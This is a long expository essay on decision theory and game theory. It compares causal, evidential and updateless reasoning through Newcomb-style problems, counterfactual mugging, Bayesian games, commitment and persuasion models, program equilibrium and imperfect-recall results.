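Even if a commitment is worth making, a causal decision theorist can deny that carrying it out is rational when the time comes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the objection that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem by saying that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get the rewards. Meacham agrees that this is a consistent explanation of why one-boxers are rich, but doesn't find it a very satisfying answer to them. Schwarz illustrates the reply with a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the demon gives the million to people it believes are disposed to take both boxes. This case is a problem for anyone who thinks a one-boxing disposition is always profitable, but less of a problem for an agent who chooses a separate policy for each situation and knows which demon it faces.

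The more important argument is about control. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz holds that an agent controls only her present act and should treat her own future acts like those of another person. He defends this with a puzzle that Arif Ahmed devised against causal decision theory. The agent can take just an opaque box, or take a transparent, empty box as well. The opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. Before anyone opens the opaque box, she must also bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

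| Plan | Payoff if the forecast was one box | Payoff if the forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

When she chooses the boxes, she can foresee that she will later trust the predictor and bet on accurate. If she is also confident that she will take one box, she expects $125 from doing so and $25 from taking two. Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory therefore has her follow the first plan. But the last plan pays $50 more than the first whatever the predictor forecast, so she could never choose the first plan from a list of complete plans.

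Schwarz sees no flaw in this. To get from the first plan to the last, she would have to change both acts, and she doesn't control both at either stage. If she can't choose a plan, he says, the planning perspective "distorts" her situation by giving her control she doesn't have. Aumann, Hart and Perry held the driver's other act fixed for the same reason.

The example is less damaging to planning than it first appears, because the conflict between plan and act comes from evaluating the plans causally. The agent who chooses act by act almost certainly collects $125. If she judged whole plans causally instead, she would be stuck in indecision, with an expected payoff of $75. But if she judged each plan by what choosing it indicates about the forecast, she would choose the first plan and also get $125.

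Other cases challenge updatelessness more strongly. One is a version of William MacAskill's "Bomb" problem in the LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have put no bomb there. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

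Judged in advance, the policy of taking the left-hand box even when it contains a bomb avoids the cleaning almost every time. It is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. So an agent who thinks burning to death is not that much worse, and who follows the best policy, has to pick up a bomb that she can see. Many philosophers regard this as a refutation of the view that agents should follow the policy that is best in advance.

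The post's suggested compromise is to stop calling this a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that being able to commit oneself is useful, so a person can resolve now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Her later acts may be irrational, but she has good reason to make herself perform them. One commenter objected that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account on which the acts are rational. In another discussion, a participant granted that the intuition against paying in counterfactual mugging has some merit for humans, whose values seem to be partly indexical. A person may care more about what actually happens to her than about what would have happened to her had the coin landed heads.

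The compromise would reduce much, but not all, of the dispute to a disagreement about a word. A commitment made today can't influence a prediction made yesterday. An agent who first hears about counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails therefore has no causal reason to adopt a commitment that covers this toss, but an updateless agent in the same position still pays.

### Which moment counts as "before"

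The root of a game tree is the planning stage, and the modeller chooses where to put it. In the absent-minded driver problem, the obvious place is the bar. Starting the tree earlier makes no difference in ordinary problems with perfect recall, but it can matter a great deal in problems with predictors.

Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth. Suppose that at age twenty she considers committing to take one box. The prediction was made twenty years earlier, so the commitment can't affect it and will only cost her the $1,000 in the other box. If she judges commitments by what they cause, the best one is to take both boxes. She gets a different answer only if she imagines being able to choose, before her birth, genes that will make her take one box.

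| Vantage point | Best policy, judged by what it causes | Best policy, judged by what it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth, with imagined control over her genes | One box | One box |
| After birth, before she meets the boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| In front of the boxes | Two boxes | One box |

"Do what you would have committed to" is therefore incomplete for a causal decision theorist unless it gives the date of the commitment. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by judging policies by what they are evidence for, which they note is equivalent to judging them causally from a point early enough for all the dependence on the agent's policy to be causal. Wei Dai's algorithm needs no date because its choice of output settles what every copy of the program does, whenever that copy runs. It is less clear what the algorithm should do here, because a predictor who reads genes may not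 be running anything like the agent's program.

The DNA case also limits how much a causal decision theorist can blame on being unable to bind herself. If the predictor examined her last week, she can say that she would have committed to one box before then if she had been able to. But if it read her DNA at birth, she would still have chosen two boxes and ended up with $1,000 even if she had been able to bind herself every day of her life.

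The same limit applies to an agent that uses causal reasoning to redesign itself. It will make itself take one box if the predictor examines it after the change, but not if the predictor examined it before. People on LessWrong call the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory). The post on commitment theory treats this as a negligible problem for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for their earlier selves to matter. That seems right in practice, but it makes the advice depend on when the first good predictor appeared, which the updateless agent was not supposed to need to know.

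## Bayesian games and payoffs that depend on the whole strategy

A version of the question about which moment counts as "before" also came up in economics, in games where each player knows something about herself that the others don't. John Harsanyi found a way to analyse such games by imagining an earlier moment when nobody had private information.

One example in Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) is a pair of competing firms that don't know each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by putting a lottery at the start of the game. Chance draws a type for each player, meaning all of her private information, from a joint distribution that everybody knows.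 Each player then sees only her own type. This is a Bayesian game, and a strategy in it assigns an act to every type the player might have.

Suppose a shop has low costs with probability 0.4 and high costs with probability 0.6, and only the owner knows which. She can cut her price or hold it. At the same time, a rival decides whether to open next door. He gets 0 if he stays away, 2 if he opens and she holds her price, and −2 if he opens and she cuts it. Her payoffs are:

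| Owner's costs and act | Rival opens | Rival stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Low costs, cut | 3 | 5 |
| Low costs, hold | 2 | 6 |
| High costs, cut | 0 | 1 |
| High costs, hold | 1 | 4 |

An owner with high costs does better by holding, whatever the rival does. The rival therefore faces a price cut at most 40% of the time and expects at least 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 from opening, so he opens. Since he opens, an owner with low costs should cut, which makes this the game's only equilibrium.

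### Why choosing before and after agree

Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls the phase before anyone knows her type "ex-ante" and the phase after each player has learned only her own type "interim". At the ex-ante phase, an owner who expects the rival to open values her strategy at

0.4 × (payoff of her act if costs are low) + 0.6 × (payoff of her act if costs are high)

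Cutting only when costs are low is worth 1.8. Always holding is worth 1.4, always cutting 1.2, and cutting only when costs are high 0.8. She doesn't need to compare all four strategies, because her low-cost act affects only the first term and her high-cost act only the second, so she can maximise each term separately. In interim choice, she maximises only the term for her actual type, without the probability in front of it, and this leads to the same act.

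In general, write U(*a*, *t*) for what a player of type *t* expects from act *a*, given the other players' strategies. Her strategy *s* is worth

V(*s*) = the sum over all types *t* of P(*t*) × U(*s*(*t*), *t*)

This sum has the same form as the one for the team member who learns a fact before acting. Changing one type's act changes only that type's term, so a strategy that is best in advance gives every type its best act. Conversely, if every type has its best act, no term can increase, so the sum can't either.

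The result extends to equilibrium because a test of one player's strategy holds the other players' strategies fixed. The argument then applies to each player in turn, so a set of strategies is an equilibrium at the ex-ante phase exactly when it is one at the interim phase. (The Brown notes reach this result by moving a type's expected payoff outside an average over types, which isn't valid because that payoff varies with the type. Changing one act at a time avoids the problem.)

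Harsanyi states one exception. If a type has probability zero, its term vanishes, so a strategy can be best in advance even if it assigns that type a terrible act. Lecture notes from Ohio State University assume that every type has positive probability, since the modeller can delete any that don't. This assumption is harmless when chance alone determines the probabilities. It wouldn't work in the Bomb problem if the predictor were perfect, because the agent's own policy would then determine whether she could ever see a bomb.

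### Harsanyi's preference for the informed player

Harsanyi used the advance stage in his calculations, but he called it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a while without knowing her own type. He held that her choice will in fact depend on what she expects given her type. Reinhard Selten suggested a model to him that avoids the unrealistic assumption. It replaces each player with a separate player for each type, and a lottery picks which of them take part. The shop game would have three players: a low-cost owner, a high-cost owner and the rival. Gilboa later divided the absentminded driver in a similar way.

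The agreement between the stages can fail when players bargain. In the sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi distinguished "immediate commitment", where players settle their whole strategies at the start, from "delayed commitment", and argued that Bayesian games call for the second. For example, suppose a contract costs a player $100 if she turns out to be one type and brings her $10,000 if she turns out to be the other. She would gladly sign it before learning her type, but not after learning that she is the type who pays.

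Harsanyi had a way to calculate strategies before players learn their private information, and he could rely on it in most games because informed players would reach the same answer on their own. When the two answers differed, he chose the informed player's, which counts against the claim that game theory already had updatelessness.

### One act in two terms

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's only decision is whether to pay after the coin lands tails. The value of its policy in advance is

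V = ½ × (payoff on heads) + ½ × (payoff on tails)

as in any other game with two equally likely chance outcomes. But Omega pays out on heads only if the agent would have paid on tails, so the act at tails affects both terms. This gives the earlier figure of $4,950 for a policy of paying (½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent sees tails and updates in the ordinary way, it drops the first term and compares −$100 with 0. The term it drops contains the whole benefit of paying.

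This conflict can arise even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If it forecasts the agent's response correctly with probability *r*, paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 in advance and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*). Paying is better in advance whenever *r* is above 0.505, but after tails it costs the agent $100 whatever *r* is.

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a more familiar case. Your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you when only two tickets are left and one of them will win $10,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks you to repay him. Another commenter agreed that you owe him the money, but a third noted that the outcomes don't seem to be linked as they are in Omega's game. If Bob would have given you a winning ticket anyway, your willingness to repay him affects only the losing branch. You may still owe him the money as a friend, but for reasons unrelated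 to the winning branch.

The advance calculation also depends on which predictors the agent thinks it might meet. One commenter invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. (A commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by treating $100 as a tenth of $10,000.) If the two predictors are equally likely, the best policy is to refuse, even though the agent will know which one it is facing when it acts. The updateless case for paying therefore depends on a prior in which No-mega is unlikely enough, a condition the original problem meets by leaving No-mega out.

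A symmetrical version of the game makes a better case for paying, because nobody has to accept a real loss for the sake of a gain in a world that didn't happen. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on both results always ends up with $9,900. An agent who conditions on the result sees that paying now costs $100 and can't affect what it would have done on the other result, so it refuses and always gets nothing.

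### Drawing the prediction into the tree

So far Omega's forecast has entered only through the payoffs. Now suppose that Omega makes the forecast by simulating the agent, and that the simulated agent has exactly the experience of being told "tails" and asked for $100. The tree then has two decision points:

- On heads, the simulated agent decides. If it pays, the real agent receives $10,000.
- On tails, the real agent decides. If it pays, it loses $100.

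The agent can't tell these points apart, so they belong to the same information set. Each path passes through the set once, so there is no absentmindedness. The agent also has no earlier act or observation to forget, so it has perfect recall. It was certain to face the request on either branch, and facing it therefore leaves the probabilities at ½ each. Ordinary conditioning now favours paying by the same $4,950 as the advance calculation did. (cousin_it's tree for this problem includes the same extra decision point.)

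The two ways of drawing the tree differ on whether an agent who sees tails may be certain that it is the real one. If *c* is its probability of being the simulated one, paying is better when 10,000*c* is more than 100(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. A small doubt is therefore enough to make paying worthwhile, but an agent that reasons by conditioning should refuse if it has no doubt.

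The original post seems to rule out the doubt. Omega is "absolutely honest" and tells the agent that the coin landed tails, which would be false if the agent were a simulation run when the coin landed heads. A defender of the tree can reply that Omega isn't lying when it runs a simulation, because it isn't speaking to anyone. The defender can add that a faithful simulation would be just as certain of tails as the real agent, and would be wrong. If both have the same evidence, it's hard to see how that evidence could entitle either to certainty. But this reply changes the problem, since an agent who pays because it might be the simulation is paying for an ordinary chance of a real benefit. Nesov wanted the benefit to be purely counterfactual, and he even asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe.

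Omega might also predict what the agent would do without simulating anybody. The post says only that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth", perhaps by proving a theorem about the agent or by relying on some reliable sign of what the agent would do. There would then be no second decision point to draw. An updateless agent would still pay, since its calculation uses only the link between its policy and the payoff.

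The tree's payoffs also assume that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If the simulated agent pays, the $10,000 goes to the real agent, and the simulated agent gets nothing. If it cares only about its own money, it has no reason to pay, and the calculation gives −$50 instead of $4,950.

Finally, the calculation depends on Omega running exactly one simulation. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads, paying out only if both agree to pay. A policy of paying then loses 50 cents per game on average. But a path through heads visits the information set twice, so the frequency rule gives the agent a probability of 2/3 of being simulated. If it assumes that the other simulation pays and credits its own act with the full $100, it expects to gain 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33 by paying. This counts the same $100 twice, as the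 driver's calculation did. The advance calculation gives the same answer however many simulations Omega runs, which is an advantage when nobody knows how the predictor works.

### Letting other people see the strategy

Economists often study people who respond to what they know of each other's strategies, so the payoffs they study often depend on a whole strategy. The standard example is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and one or more followers observe it before they act (Sauerberg and Oesterheld).

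The shop owner does much better as a leader. Suppose that before learning her costs, she can publicly commit to cutting her price whatever they turn out to be. The rival would lose 2 by opening, so he stays away. She then averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, compared with 1.8 in the original equilibrium. She can improve on this by cutting just often enough to deter him, which means half the time if he stays away when he is indifferent. Cutting costs her less when her own costs are low, so she should always cut then, and cut one time in six when her costs are high. This strategy is worth

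0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 4) = 4.1

Her payoff no longer splits into separate terms for the two types. Her plan for high costs helps determine whether a rival opens when her costs are low. Once the rival has stayed away, she would like to abandon the strategy, because holding the price gives her 6 instead of 5 if her costs are low and 4 instead of 1 if they are high. If she were free to do this, the rival would foresee it and open.

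Like an updateless agent, the leader evaluates whole strategies and accepts a loss in one situation to gain in another. But the model removes her later choice rather than giving her a reason to go through with the price cut. Her commitment also works by deterring the rival, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging never had a chance to announce anything to Omega. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study how hard it is to compute the best commitment, including in Bayesian games, assuming the leader can commit.

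Research on persuasion makes a similar assumption. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge initially give guilt a probability of 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. With a fully informative investigation, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

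When the result points to innocence, the prosecutor wants to report guilt anyway. But if he always did, his report would carry no information and the judge would always acquit. The value of reporting guilt therefore depends on what he would have reported in other cases, much as Omega's reward depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

Kamenica and Gentzkow deal with the temptation by assuming that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result, which they defend as a reasonable approximation in many settings. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, organisations bind themselves by contract or reputation, and leading medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that letting the sender withhold results makes no difference as long as the receiver can verify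 whatever the sender does disclose. None of this shows that a prosecutor who was free to lie would be irrational to do so.

Reputation could also make an ordinary agent pay Omega. LessWrong's old wiki page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's argument that the agent should pay if the game recurs, because paying improves its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. Causal decision theory also seems to recommend paying in that case. In Nesov's version, however, Omega never comes back.

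Later economists varied how far the sender can commit. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes releases its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor's official report likewise reaches the judge with some probability, and otherwise he can write whatever he likes. He can still get convictions 60% of the time if that probability is at least 4/7, because he can make the official investigation more accurate to offset his own lies. Below 4/7, the judge never convicts, because even a perfectly accurate investigation can't make a report of guilt believable enough.

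Frechette (2017) presented an experiment with a planning stage and an action stage. The sender chooses a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, and the receiver sees the rule. The sender then learns the colour and may secretly revise her choice. The message comes from the original rule with probability ρ, and otherwise from the revision. The experimenter sets ρ, so the sender doesn't have to decide whether she ought to stick to her plan.

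A sender can sometimes do without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the sender gathers information privately and then chooses what to disclose. The receiver can verify what she discloses but doesn't know how many experiments she was able to run. Under general conditions, she can do as well as a sender with full commitment. This result comes from the way information flows in the model, and it gives her no reason to keep to a plan once doing so would make her worse off.

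### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) came closer to the setting of updateless decision theory. Two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each submits a computer program to play for them. Suppose each gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In Tennenholtz's version, each program can read the other's text before it acts. In his equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both programs cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

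Tennenholtz proves a much more general result. In any game with finitely many options, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the others did everything they could to hold her payoff down. All the players submit the same program, which plays each player's part in the combination if the texts match and punishes anyone whose text differs. The result therefore allows a great many equilibria and gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

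The matching condition is also fragile, since two programs that differ by one character will defect even if they would behave identically. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for a less fragile alternative. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already used the logic of provability to build programs that cooperate without being exact copies. Yudkowsky was a coauthor, so people from the LessWrong side of the dispute helped develop this part of game theory. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces games between submitted programs back to a 1984 paper by McAfee, and lists among the forerunners a 1998 work by Rubinstein, who had published the absentminded driver the year before. It also proves that programs which work by simulating each other can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they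 share a source of randomness.

In Tennenholtz's model, two programmers choose their programs in advance, and in equilibrium each choice is an ordinary best reply to the other. The programs then execute their instructions. The cooperating program looks updateless because it cooperates even though, by the time it runs, the other program's text is fixed and defecting against a program that is going to cooperate would bring 4 instead of 3. But nobody in the model can choose to defect at that point. Wei Dai wanted to know how an agent should choose when the agent is itself the program.

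## Can reasoning on the spot recover the plan?

An agent that is itself a program may not need an updateless theory. It could update on everything it observes, form a belief about where in the problem it is, and choose the act with the highest expected payoff. If this always led to the planned act, updateless decision theory would only be another route to behaviour that ordinary reasoning already supports. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, in any of the game trees they studied, a player who can randomise and reasons on the spot can judge the best plan optimal. Later writers extended the result as far as Newcomb's problem.

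Such a result depends on the player's belief about where she is, which she can form by the frequency rule (generalised thirding) or by the path rule. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, call the path rule generalised double-halving. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a double-halfer assigns tails probability ½ when she wakes and still does after learning that it is Monday.

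It also depends on whether she treats her behaviour on other visits to the same information set as varying with her present act, as an evidential decision theorist does, or as fixed, as a causal decision theorist does. Tewolde and colleagues note that changing the act on one visit while holding the others fixed may not match any strategy the player could have chosen at the start. For instance, a driver who cannot randomise can consider leaving the highway on this visit only, but no strategy available to him in the bar continues at one intersection and exits at the other.

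### Why the best plan passes

In modern terms, Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 is that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal for a causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding.

The proof compares two quantities. One is the slope of the plan's value, meaning how fast the value rises as the player shifts a little probability from one act to another throughout the information set. The other is how much she expects to gain, on the spot, from taking the second act instead of the first just once. They are related by

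slope of the plan's value = expected number of visits × gain on the spot

For the driver, the slope is 4 − 6*p* and he expects to visit 1 + *p* intersections, so continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*) at an intersection.

To see why this holds in general, suppose the player shifts a tiny probability ε to some act on every visit. At each point, this adds to her expected payoff ε times the probability of reaching the point times the gain from taking the act there. The total effect is the sum over the points, apart from trips on which the shift changes her act more than once. Those trips have a probability of order ε², so they don't matter when ε is small enough. Generalised thirding weights the points by the same reaching probabilities, divided by their sum, which is the expected number of visits. The gain on the spot is therefore the slope of her expected payoff with respect to ε,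 divided by the expected number of visits.

If some act looked better on the spot than one the best plan prescribes, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the plan, which is impossible if the plan is already the best. This argument needs a player who can randomise, because a player without a coin can't make small shifts in probability. That is why the driver with no coin fails to endorse "always continue" on the spot, although it is his best plan.

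Tewolde and colleagues sharpen the result by showing that the strategies a causal thirder can endorse are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the planning problem. For a game tree, these are the strategies from which no small shift of probability gives a gain proportional to the size of the shift.

### Plans that pass without being best

A strategy can meet that condition and still be bad. Suppose the payoffs are instead 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second, and 2 at the end of the highway. The driver's plan is now worth (1 − *p*) + 2*p*², so the best plan is never to exit, which yields 2. But if he expects to exit whenever he can, he will conclude that he is at the first intersection and that continuing would only take him to the second, where he would exit and get 0. He therefore exits and gets 1. He can also endorse *p* = ¼, where the slope is zero because the value is at its minimum,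 0.875.

An evidential decision theorist who uses double-halving avoids this trap. When he considers always continuing, he supposes that he does so at both intersections, which would bring him 2. With double-halving, he then ranks his options as he did in the bar. What a player does at an information set can't affect the probability of reaching it at all, and double-halving divides the planning probability of each path through the set by this fixed number. She therefore ranks her possible behaviours at the set in the same order on the spot as in advance, as long as her behaviour at other information sets stays fixed.

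With only one information set, as in the driver's problem, this player endorses exactly the best plans. With several, she may also endorse worse ones. Tewolde and colleagues compare her to a group of players, one for each information set, who share a payoff and each choose well given what the others do. Such a group can settle on a combination of choices that they could improve only by changing more than one choice at once.

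The three standards give different results in one of their examples. The player chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she faces the same choice again and cannot tell the second time from the first. Choosing R either time leads to a second information set, where she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 if she chooses L, then R, then X; 1 if she chooses R first and then Y; and nothing otherwise.

| Strategy | Value in advance | Causal, with thirding | Evidential, with double-halving |
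|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Endorses | Rejects |
| R, then Y | 1 | Endorses | Endorses |
| L or R with equal chance, then X | 5/4 | Endorses | Endorses |

Under the first strategy, a single switch to L or R gains nothing, so a player who reasons causally has no reason to change. A player who reasons evidentially considers mixing L and R on every visit and rejects C. Under the second strategy, though, she gets nothing if she changes only her last choice to X, and she loses by mixing in L while she still expects to choose Y. To reach the third strategy, she would have to change her choices at both sets together.

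A planning-optimal strategy always passes the evidential test, and a strategy that passes the evidential test always passes the causal one. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, and in part to Piccione and Rubinstein. In games without absentmindedness, the causal and evidential tests coincide, so the inferior plan in the forgetful card game passes both.

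### Beliefs and decision theories have to match

The result fails if the belief rules are swapped, as an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows. The player wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of an earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 on heads, Right pays 2 per waking on tails, and the other two combinations pay nothing. The table also includes a version where Left pays 3 on heads.

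| Method | Left and Right when heads pays 5 | Left and Right when heads pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in advance | 2.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Causal, with thirding | 5/3 and 4/3 | 1 and 4/3 |
| Evidential, with halving | 2.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Evidential, with thirding | 5/3 and 8/3 | 1 and 8/3 |
| Causal, with halving | 2.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |

The best plan is Left in the first version and Right in the second. An evidential thirder chooses Right in the first version because she counts the second waking twice, once in her belief and once in her payoff. A causal halfer doesn't count it at all and chooses Left in the second. (Some people accept the evidential thirder's reasoning anyway. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends views of this kind against the charge of double counting and against bets that lead to a sure loss.)

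A further weakness of the evidential result is that it assumes a choice at one information set gives the player no evidence about her choices at others. An evidential decision theorist has little reason to accept this when two sets are nearly alike. The following game has the same expected payoffs as one in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* The player is equally likely to wake once in a white room, once in a black room, or once in each with no memory of the first waking. Left pays 3 if there is only one waking. Right pays 2 per waking if there are two.

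In advance, always choosing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and always choosing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. When she wakes in the white room, the probability that there are two wakings is ½ under either belief rule. If she takes her choice as evidence of what she would do in the black room, Right is worth ½ × 4 = 2 and Left is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so she chooses Right. She would reason the same way in the black room. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) uses the evidence that her choice in one "symmetric" situation of this kind gives about her choice in another to construct bets that guarantee her a loss, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

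Her mistake comes from updating. In the white room, she stops counting the case where she wakes only once, in the black room, and where a habit of choosing Left would also have earned 3. But she still counts the effect of her choice on the black room in the case where she wakes twice. She could become consistent by ignoring that effect, as in the theorem. An updateless agent instead keeps counting the case she dropped, and also chooses Left.

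### A theorem proved twice

Jessica Taylor published a version of Proposition 3 for updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2016, under the title *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here amounts to generalised thirding. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, an agent moves from state to state, sees an observation in each, and has to choose its act from the current observation alone. All the states that produce the same observation therefore form, in effect, one information set.

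Taylor's proof, like the one above, uses the effect of a small shift in probability. She also notes that the converse fails, for the same reason that players who share a payoff can be in an equilibrium that isn't their best.

The post itself doesn't mention Piccione and Rubinstein. It lists the absentminded driver among the problems it covers, but compares its analysis only with "some previous work on memoryless POMDPs", a type of model that computer scientists use for agents with incomplete information. A reader later pointed out in the comments that the result is in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, which introduced the driver problem, and gave the page number. Another added that Aumann, Hart and Perry also discuss how optimal policies fit with causal reasoning.

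The claim of prior art is plainly right for this theorem. Piccione and Rubinstein proved it in one of the best-known papers on the subject, nineteen years before Taylor, a contributor to updateless decision theory, proved it again. Taylor applied it more widely. She pointed out that the framework covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, which Piccione and Rubinstein had no occasion to consider. But that step concerns how to model a predictor, and the mathematics is the same once the copy is in the model.

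Taylor also wanted the result to have a practical use. She found updateless decision theory philosophically satisfying but "not a very direct algorithm", because the agent must search all policies for the best one. A description of how such an agent acts from moment to moment might lead to a faster method, at least in some cases.

### From copies to predictors

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach can go in problems where something in the world depends on the agent's policy. They start with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, and the agent gives probability ½ to being that simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the real agent's opaque box to contain $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

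½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theorists traditionally defend taking both boxes, but here they take one. They do so whenever the probability of being the simulated agent is above 1/1001, provided the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

An imperfect predictor fits the same pattern. If its prediction is right 75% of the time, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues model this by letting the predictor toss a coin. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and bases its decision on the result. The agent then acts once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being simulated and a halfer gives it 1/4. The thirder calculates that one-boxing is ahead by about $332,667, which equals the slope of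 the plan's value, $499,000, divided by 1.5, the number of times the agent expects to act.

Their most instructive case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. When Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

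*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

A simple procedure produces this curve. Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 does what most of the simulations do, and otherwise does the opposite. Two decisions require six simulations, so a thirder in Dorothea's position assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

A simulated Dorothea affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If she expects to cooperate for certain, they never disagree, so cooperating gains nothing in a simulation and lowers her payoff by 2 if she is real. She therefore can't endorse that strategy. If she expects to defect for certain, the simulations again never disagree, so she has no reason to switch to cooperating and can endorse defecting. There are also two mixed strategies at which cooperating and defecting look equally good.

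| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The best plan is in the last row, as the theorem guarantees. But causal reasoning with thirding also endorses the middle row, which is the worst policy available to Dorothea.

Simulations can't reproduce every dependence. Suppose a twin cooperated with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* = ½ and 0 when *p* = 0. At *p* = ½, all her simulations might happen to defect, however many she ran. She would then have the same evidence as at *p* = 0 and would have to defect, so she couldn't be certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues show that a dependence comes from a fixed number of simulated acts exactly when it is a polynomial that one can write with only non-negative coefficients.

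For other smooth dependences, they imitate the slope of the curve near the policy the agent expects to follow. They also give a rule that needs no simulations, called generalised generalised thirding, which weights the agent's credence in being some part of the world by how strongly that part responds to the agent's policy. They prove that a causal decision theorist who uses this rule can endorse any planning-optimal policy if the dependence is differentiable.

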